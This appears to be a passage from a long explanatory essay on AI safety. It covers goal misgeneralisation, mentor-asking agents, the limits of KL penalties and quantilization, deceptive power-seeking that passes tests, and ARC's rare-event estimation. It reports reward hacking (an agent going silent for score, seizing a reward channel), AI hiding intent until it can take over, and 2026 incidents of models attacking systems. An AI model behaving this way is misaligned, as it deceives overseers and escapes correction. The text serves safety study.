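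More varied training helps a lot. Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun became much rarer when 2 per cent of training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere. But designers can vary only what they can safely put into training, and they can't safely include a fully open valve.

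In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask a mentor for help. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, and it chose the action whenever the first agent asked. The researchers tested seven ways of deciding when to ask, each on 1,000 levels.

Five of them used the probabilities the agent gave to its actions, on the theory that an agent in an unfamiliar situation would be unsure what to do. The other two used a detector that learns to enclose the training data in the smallest possible sphere and flags whatever falls outside. One applied it to the raw picture and the other to the agent's internal features. The agent asked whenever a score passed a threshold based on its usual level in training.

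All seven methods helped the agent reach the coin more often than it did alone. But with the five that relied on its action probabilities, the agent mostly asked for help at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than these five methods and about as well as the other two, probably because the agent got some help early in the level.

To find out what went wrong, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask for help. This can't be done in practice, but it shows how much better an asking rule could be, and both systems did far better than the practical methods. The one given the raw picture asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin in view and 13.4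 per cent without it. It seemed to ask near ledges, where coins often were, without any sign of recognising a coin.

The agent probably never learned to represent the coin, since running to the right was enough. If so, no threshold on its internal state could reveal that the coin had moved. The picture did contain that information, though, and *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that kept learning from the changed levels, without any reward there, generalised to the correct goal.

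A larger follow-up suggests that the problem isn't limited to one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot tasks. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. Among systems trained on the test conditions, those that saw the raw observations did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those limited to the agent's internal state.

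Danesh and colleagues also found a way to choose a threshold when no expert is available during training. They trained a weaker copy of the agent on a few tasks and let it practise asking the original agent for help. This works if the weak copy fails in roughly the way the original will fail later. Most of the remaining shortfall came from the rules for when to ask for help, which were too simple.

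Asking at random is much less useful for preventing a catastrophe than it is in CoinRun. An operator that asks at random on 10 per cent of steps has only a 10 per cent chance of asking just before it opens the valve, which is when it needs to ask. Asking later, as at the far wall in CoinRun, would be too late.

A fair test of an alarm would keep the hazards secret from its designers. One team would train an agent, decide when it should ask, and then stop making changes. A second team would invent several hundred new hazards and count how often the agent asked before the irreversible step, compared with random asking at the same rate. If the alarm missed none of 300 hazards, its miss rate would probably be below 1 per cent, at least for hazards the second team could think of. The researchers should also check, as Trinh and colleagues did, whether a system trained with the answers can find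 the hazard in the agent's internal state. If it can't, they should look for better features before adjusting the threshold.

### Staying close to an imitation of people

Another approach avoids the need for an alarm by keeping the agent close to what a trusted person would do. Developers already do something similar with language models. They first train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to improve it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*, the average over the agent's behaviour of

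ln(agent's probability of what it does / original model's probability of the same thing).

The budget is measured in *nats*. With a total of 10 nats, an agent can adopt with certainty any behaviour to which the original model gave a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000. With 20 nats, the minimum is about 1 in 485 million.

This works well if the original model is the trusted person. If an engineer would never open the valve, an agent that opens it is infinitely far from the engineer, and no finite budget allows it. But developers have only an imitation of the engineer. Suppose the imitation gives opening the valve a probability of 1 in 1,000, because nothing in its data rules that out. A budget of 6.9 nats then allows an agent to open the valve every time.

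In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that this weakness is severe for an ideal Bayesian imitator with a simplicity prior. Roughly, they show that once a simple event happens for the first time, some policy will earn nearly the highest reward the imitator's predictions allow while staying close to the imitator. The length of a short program limits how far this policy needs to diverge from the imitator over the rest of the agent's life. This limit doesn't depend on how careful the people in the data were.

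The proof uses twin hypotheses about people instead of worlds. For every hypothesis about how the people act, there is another in which they act the same way until event E and then pursue the agent's reward as effectively as possible. Both fit the data equally well until E happens. The second needs a longer program because it must also specify E, the reward and how much reward to aim for. If the addition takes 20 bits, the imitator assigns these twins about a millionth of its total probability. Switching to their behaviour then adds about 14 nats to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, and continuing that behaviour adds nothing more.

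More data helps very little. It makes simple new events rarer, but the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This matters when the reward is imperfect, because a policy may get nearly maximal reward by taking control of the reward channel.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. Another program scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward depended on these scores. The agent's divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation also had to stay within a fixed limit.

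With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent used much of its budget at the start, because the model can easily predict further silence once it has begun. It also stopped leaving blank lines, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behaviour but kept it up less reliably.

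Another language model compared the conversations and rated the original teacher above the 20-nat agent in 88.7 per cent of cases, and above the 10-nat agent in 84.7 per cent. The effect did not weaken when the conversation was made longer with the same budget, as empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A developer who looks only at the average divergence per word could therefore miss a large change in behaviour.

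The experiment used one model and one task, and a silent teacher isn't a catastrophe. The agent settled on silence because it was simple and earned a high reward, without anything like the planning in the theorem. But Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher would respond this way in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent stayed within its allowed distance from the imitation while moving much further from the people it imitated.

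They propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. Suppose three models of the engineer give opening the valve probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0, and routine work is the only other action. The imitator then opens the valve with probability 0, does routine work with probability 0.95, and asks for help with probability 0.05. If the true model is among the plausible ones, an agent at any finite distance from this imitator never does anything the engineer would never do.

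The ideal version asks less and less often, but nobody knows how to build a practical one. A group of separately trained networks might approximate it, though Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible.

### When leaving the valve shut is the disaster

So far, the operator could always fall back on routine work for a reward of 0.8. Now suppose the valve may be a relief valve. In one world, opening it ruins the plant, as before, and routine work is safe. In the other, pressure is building and will burst the plant after 100 steps unless someone opens the valve. Opening it would also raise the reward to 0.9. Routine work looks the same in both worlds until the plant bursts.

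If p is again the probability that opening is disastrous, the choice at the last safe step is between

0.9(1 − p) for opening the valve and 0.8p for leaving it shut.

The operator should open the valve if p is below about 53 per cent, compared with 11 per cent in the original example. If p is between 11 and 53 per cent, the operator should work as usual until the last safe step and then open the valve. Holding back is still useful until then because it gives the operator time to ask an engineer or try a small opening.

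A pessimist who considers both worlds also waits. At the last step, both choices have a worst case of 0, so it can't choose between them by worst-case reasoning. Cohen and Hutter's agent would then defer to its mentor. Without a mentor, the result would depend on the designers' tie-breaking rule.

An alarm for new actions might never go off, because the operator can ruin the plant by doing what it has always done. But the operator has also never kept the valve shut for a 101st step. This counts as an untested action only if the description includes how long the valve has been shut, so the problem of choosing features applies to inaction too.

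Real systems have similar problems. A self-driving car can't always stop safely where it is, and software that halts halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable. The best fallback can also change during a task. Before the move begins, the software can safely do nothing, but partway through, finishing may be safer than stopping.

### What keeps mistakes small

Any fallback needs a reason to be safe. Early humanity had no mentor, and Kosoy attributes the safety of its fallback partly to inborn instincts and partly to physics. Random actions can do irreversible local damage, such as breaking a vase, but they are unlikely to do irreversible damage globally. Most effects are local, and large-scale destruction usually takes concentrated energy or careful organisation, as building a bomb does.

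This seems right for someone with bare hands in a forest, but much less so for someone in a control room. If one button in a hundred ruins the plant, an operator who presses a random button at each step has a 63 per cent chance of ruining it within 100 steps. A trained agent also looks for actions with high reward, so it may find a rare sequence that random behaviour would almost never produce.

When many sites run copies of the same software, one mistake can also affect all of them at once. Suppose 10,000 plants each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin on a certain day. If their operators make mistakes independently, one plant fails on average, and the others can learn from it. If the operators are identical and all make the same mistake together, there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that every plant fails. The expected loss is one plant in both cases, but a shared mistake leaves no plant to learn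 from it.

Kosoy suggests that imitation and *quantilization* could give an AI the safe starting point. A quantilizer ranks the actions a trusted policy might take and picks at random from the best few per cent, weighted by how often the policy would take them. If it picks from the best 1 per cent, it can make any disaster at most 100 times as likely as the trusted policy would. A one-in-a-million risk becomes at most 1 in 10,000. But if the policy is an imitation that opens the valve once in 1,000 times, the quantilizer could open it as often as once in 10. Quantilization therefore has the same weakness as a KL penalty when the imitator is unsure what the person would do.

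Physical and organisational limits are probably a better substitute for the locality that protected early humans. A company can give each copy control of only one plant, limit how quickly it can act, and run different software at different sites. These measures limit the damage from some mistakes that nobody foresaw. They don't help when someone has to open a valve in time, and a strict limit on speed could make that problem worse.

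Developers can test a proposed fallback by interrupting the agent at random moments in simulators and on spare equipment, then checking for lasting damage. If 3,000 interruptions cause none, the risk per interruption is probably below 1 in 1,000 under those conditions. They also need to leave the system in its fallback state for a long time, because the relief valve would pass any test shorter than 100 steps. If a danger takes years to build up, they would have to rely on records from similar plants or on knowledge of what is behind the valve.

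## Is the danger ignorance or intent, and can developers test for it?

Holding back from new actions makes an operator safer only if the danger comes from ignorance. The operator might instead know exactly what the valve does and open it anyway. Better beliefs would not make that operator safe, so its developers would have to find out what it wants as well as what it expects.

### By accident or on purpose

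In Kosoy's work on delegation, an agent asks a mentor for help so that it doesn't enter a trap unknowingly. When Rohin Shah summarised this work in the Alignment Newsletter's *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, he objected that an AI system was extremely unlikely to take an irreversible catastrophic action by accident. He worried much more about a system that works against people and takes such an action on purpose. His view is plausible for the largest disasters, which usually take planning, but less so for a plant where one turn of a handle is enough to cause a disaster.

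Kosoy replied that most intentional catastrophes can be seen as ignorance, and gave two examples. The first is a *corrupt state*, in which the specified reward no longer matches the reward the designers intended. An agent that takes over its reward channel does so deliberately, but it may not know which states are corrupt. The second is a malign hypothesis like the one about Adversaria. Such a hypothesis predicts well until it can mislead the agent into a catastrophe. It has a goal, but the agent is simply mistaken in believing it. The main exception, Kosoy said, is harmful processes inside a learning system that violate the boundary between the agent and its environment.

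### Would the missing fact change the choice?

We can test Kosoy's reply by giving the agent the fact it supposedly lacks and seeing whether it acts differently. Suppose opening the valve ruins the plant but makes the reward meter read 1 forever. One operator wants the plant to run well and treats the meter only as evidence that it does. If this operator gives probability c to the meter being right, it values opening the valve at c, and it opens the valve when c is above 0.8. If its owners convince it that the meter will be wrong, c drops to 0 and it leaves the valve shut, so its problem is well described as ignorance.

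Another operator wants the meter to read 1. For this operator, opening the valve is worth 1 whatever c is. It may know that opening the valve will ruin the plant and horrify the owners, but neither fact affects its choice. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain what it does, and more knowledge could make it more dangerous by helping it find the valve sooner.

Kosoy's remedy is to build an agent of the first kind. Designers take each hypothesis about which states are corrupt and replace those states with a trap where the reward is 0. The agent then learns which states to avoid by watching the mentor. This usefully turns a problem of intent into one of ignorance, but it works because of how the designers set up the agent's goal. A neural network trained to get high readings might have learned to pursue either a healthy plant or a high reading, since both goals earned the same reward in training.

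The malign hypothesis fits Kosoy's description better. Suppose it has 32 times the weight of the true hypothesis and predicts that opening the valve is safe, while the true one predicts ruin. An agent that averages the two values opening the valve at 0.9 × 32/33, or about 0.87, and opens it. Kosoy's agent delegates instead and watches the mentor. If the malign hypothesis gives the mentor a 0.05 probability of opening the valve at each step, the two hypotheses have about equal weight after 68 steps without an opening. After 158 steps, the malign hypothesis's weight falls below 0.01, and an agent with that threshold discards it. The agent lacked a fact and learned it from the mentor's behaviour. But if the malign hypothesis had started with 1,000 times the weight of the true one, the agent would have discarded the true hypothesis before delegating.

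Shah replied that finding the right set of hypotheses seemed the main difficulty, and that many more hypotheses would describe capable behaviour than behaviour that is both capable and safe. Kosoy answered that any system clever enough to cause or prevent a global catastrophe must already model people, so modelling the mentor as well shouldn't be much harder. Shah also asked whether delegation was just a more efficient way to have a human review every action. Kosoy said the current version was more or less that, with a very conservative reviewer.

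Kosoy and Shah were partly talking about different systems. Kosoy was describing properties a learning algorithm could have, while Shah was thinking of trained systems and doubted that their implicit priors would look anything like the universal prior. For trained systems, Shah's worry seems more pressing, since ignorance probably doesn't explain most of the 2026 incidents on real websites.

### The developer's untested action

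Developers face a version of the valve problem when they decide how much power to give an AI system. A system that would never seize power and one that would seize it only when it could succeed behave alike in every test without a real opportunity to seize it. Passing more of these tests therefore doesn't change the odds of which kind of system the developers have.

As with the valve, the equivalence must be exact. Suppose the power-seeking system mistakes one test in 1,000 for a real opportunity and acts on it. Then 3,000 clean tests reduce the probability that the developer has such a system from 10 per cent to about 0.55 per cent. If it makes this mistake only once in a billion tests, 3,000 clean tests barely change that probability.

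The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks the problem has no solution. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with the rule "tell humans the truth until I gain power". In his example, a model following the second rule starts lying at midnight on 1 January 2026. Both rules fit all the data until then, so he concludes that researchers can't find out which one a model has learned until it's too late.

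Arvan's argument is right about behaviour but proves less than he claims. Two rules that fit the same data need not be equally probable, and a rule with an arbitrary date takes longer to describe. A condition such as "when I can succeed" may be much shorter, at least for a system that already understands power. A network that follows a rule with such a switch must also contain something that detects when to switch. Researchers might find that mechanism before the switch happens, although Arvan argues that studies of a network's internals face the same limits as other tests.

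Barnett and Gillen (2024) use a *counting argument* in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*. They argue that many goals are consistent with an AI's behaviour in training, so developers shouldn't expect it to have the one they wanted. They add that an AI doing new science must learn new facts and skills as it works, so it will keep changing after its developers have tested it.

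Counting the possible bad goals can't by itself show that one is likely, because the likelihood also depends on how strongly training favours each of them. The experiment with seven binary digits showed that a preference for simple functions can lead a network to the right function among a vast number that fit the training data.

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that training could favour a bad goal. An AI that wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in evaluations. If training happened to push a capable system towards such a goal, good evaluation results would reinforce it. So an AI that passes evaluations could have either good values or a strong wish to pass.

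### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned about advanced AI, think this problem makes building superintelligence unacceptable. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers have to align an AI before it can kill everyone or resist correction, and that the alignment must still hold once it can. Every test that people can safely fail takes place before that point.

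In one thought experiment, people make their co-worker Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. Bob may behave well because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. Abusing mock power in a town is also a very different option from ordering a real army to intimidate a parliament.

Developers could instead convince an AI that it has a real opportunity, and train it not to take it. Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons why this doesn't close the gap:

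- An AI that developers can fool is weaker than the one they are worried about.
- Being told about a weapon differs from having built one and understanding it in detail.
- The AI may change as it becomes more capable, or build successors whose internals differ from anything the developers studied.

With a good enough theory of how AI minds work, developers could check whether a staged opportunity puts the AI in the same internal state as a real one. This theory would be a linking hypothesis, like the operator's assumption that a trickle through the valve is evidence about a full flow. Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody could test the theory where it matters without giving an AI the real opportunity. They see the same weakness in using several superintelligences to police one another, because that would also have to work the first time.

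Yudkowsky and Soares use Newton's mechanics as their example of a well-tested theory that fails in new conditions. Newton's formula for momentum is off by about 0.005 per cent at 1 per cent of the speed of light, but at 90 per cent it gives less than half the true value. They imagine aliens who promise Earth great wealth if it completes an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy it if the delivery fails. Scientists with centuries of accurate predictions would think they were ready, and a regulator would have to refuse the offer because of a small unexplained anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

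Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they understand a system well. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere had a theory of nuclear reactions that they could check in the laboratory. AI developers have no comparable theory of a trained network's goals. But the argument shows only that safe tests can't rule out a change in behaviour. How likely a change is depends on how AI systems generalise.

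### What everyday behaviour shows

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu think there is already good evidence about AIs' intent. (Peter Barnett, who wrote with Gillen, is a different person.) Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in training, and developers often give models new tools and powers, yet people rarely, if ever, catch the models plotting to kill everyone. The three argue that nothing an AI does can refute a theory that doesn't count good behaviour as evidence of good motives.

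They compare this to a colleague who brings homemade cookies to work. The gift is consistent with a plan to poison everyone, and with many other bad motives, but nobody should believe in such a plan without specific evidence.

This is a good objection to treating a possible danger as a likely one. But our trust in the colleague also comes from long experience of people who had real opportunities to poison their co-workers and didn't. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could have taken over the world and chose not to.

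Barnett and colleagues also deny that there is a sharp line between AI that can't take over the world and AI that can. They point out that Microsoft can't easily be shut down like a tool, but can't easily take over the world either. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range, where they can resist control in some circumstances but people can still correct them. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI made its models much easier to control by releasing them, observing problems and fixing them.

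Both sides have to extrapolate, and both can accept that good behaviour in one ordinary situation is evidence about the next. They disagree about whether a real chance to take control is just another unfamiliar situation or a change that makes earlier behaviour a poor guide. Barnett and colleagues see it as the end of a continuum that developers can explore in small steps. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system's behaviour may depend on whether it could succeed in taking control, so its behaviour at the last step can differ from its behaviour at every earlier one.

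The size of the disagreement can be expressed as a number. Let s be the probability that a system which would eventually seize power gives itself away earlier, while people can still recover. If a developer starts at 10 per cent and sees no warning signs, the remaining probability is

0.10(1 − s) / (0.10(1 − s) + 0.90).

It drops to about 2.2 per cent with s = 0.8, but only to 9.1 per cent with s = 0.1. Barnett and colleagues have reason to expect a high s, because weaker systems make mistakes and try things that don't work. A low s is more likely if systems become good at waiting before they become powerful, or if capabilities grow so fast that few intermediate systems exist.

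Warning signs also help only if developers can fix the cause. Retraining might remove a system's wish for power or only make it more careful about when to act, and developers could not tell which from good behaviour afterwards. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects the path from today's misbehaviour to an attempted takeover to be fairly continuous, but he doubts that watching current methods fail will show developers how to replace them. He gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He also thinks developers may misapply methods that could work.

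The incidents of 2026 support part of each position. Developers saw dangerous behaviour while its effects were still small, as Barnett and colleagues would predict. But models that usually behaved well also attacked real systems in unusual conditions, so their everyday behaviour predicted these attacks poorly.

### Estimating a risk without seeing a failure

Developers would have a way out of this dispute if they could learn about rare behaviour from the network itself. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes estimating

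Pr(C(M(x)) = 1) for inputs x drawn from a distribution D.

Here M is the AI system and C is a detector that outputs 1 if the system's action is catastrophic. The input distribution D can be broad enough to give real opportunities at least a tiny probability. Suppose one input in a trillion looks to the system like a chance to seize power. Developers would need about a trillion random tests to see it act once, but they might be able to calculate the probability from the network's structure.

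A system that seeks power only when it could succeed would then have a higher estimated risk than a harmless one, even if both had passed every test. The proposal assumes that catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to take by accident, which is close to Shah's view. The assumption doesn't hold for the valve, because an ignorant operator could open it too. A high estimate would give the owners reason to keep the valve locked, but they still wouldn't know whether the operator was ignorant or malicious.

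ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how structure could help. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, researchers can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the results to get 10^−18. Random testing would need about 10^18 samples to find one case. But the estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If one cause produces all three together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

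The 2024 proposal describes a small network that shows how such an error can arise. The network's first layer performs a complicated calculation with a yes-or-no answer. The second layer repeats the calculation and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time may treat the answers as two unrelated coin flips and estimate a 50 per cent chance of a match.

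### First results

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested early methods on language models with one, two or four layers. For each of eight kinds of input, they chose 256 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) that a model would output with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs of the model, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

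The most accurate methods used *importance sampling*. They search for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then weight each hit to correct for the search. If an input is a million times more common in the search than in the original distribution, a hit on it counts as a millionth of a hit. Another method splits the network's internal activity on each input into two parts, then recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it treats the two parts as independent. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

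Importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behaviour, so it can fail in the same cases as ordinary searches for such inputs. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods that don't need to find one. Their tests covered only single tokens, whereas a real catastrophe would probably involve a long series of actions.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, divide a rare event into stages. If each of nine stages has a one-in-ten chance of leading to the next, the event has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Their method simulates a network's internal activity and, at each stage, keeps the cases closest to producing the rare output. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates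 counted much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate, which may be the safer error for catastrophes.

ARC has since estimated a network's average output from its weights, without running it. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of this method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. A million ordinary samples give little information about events much rarer than one in a million, but with the same amount of computation, ARC's method sometimes estimated a probability of one in 100 million to within 30 per cent.

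These networks had random weights and had learned nothing, so they had no goals to discover. The method relies on regularities in random networks that training can break. ARC describes the result as the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder next step.

### What a usable estimate would need

A catastrophe detector might be a weaker, trusted AI that examines each proposed action. If it could not recognise some catastrophes, the estimate would leave them out. If it also wrongly flagged one harmless action in a billion, these false alarms would hide the difference between a safe system and one that acts catastrophically once in a trillion inputs.

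Part of the "before and after" problem returns because the estimate doesn't cover opportunities that the input distribution D leaves out, and the AI might foresee one that its developers don't. ARC hopes eventually to include everything the AI knows about its future inputs in the estimate. But a distribution that gives real opportunities even a tiny probability would already improve on tests that contain none.

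Exact estimates are generally infeasible because computing them is at least NP-hard. ARC is aiming for estimates that use all the information available to the training process. Suppose the puzzle with 100 switches has 100 conditions, each involving three switches. A random setting meets each condition with probability 7/8, so if the conditions were independent, it would meet all of them with probability (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million. This is a reasonable guess for a randomly chosen puzzle, but it could be far too low if training had favoured puzzles with many solutions. An estimator therefore has to take into account how training shaped the network.

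*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account, says an estimator should never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This avoids the assumption that divides Barnett and colleagues from Yudkowsky and Soares, but the estimator then needs another source of information. ARC plans to record structure as it forms during training, partly because a finished network could be too hard to interpret. The account says ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use such structure. It also says the most neglected part of the programme is the question of what an AI should be aligned to.

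Christiano describes the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. He gives less than a 50 per cent chance to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.
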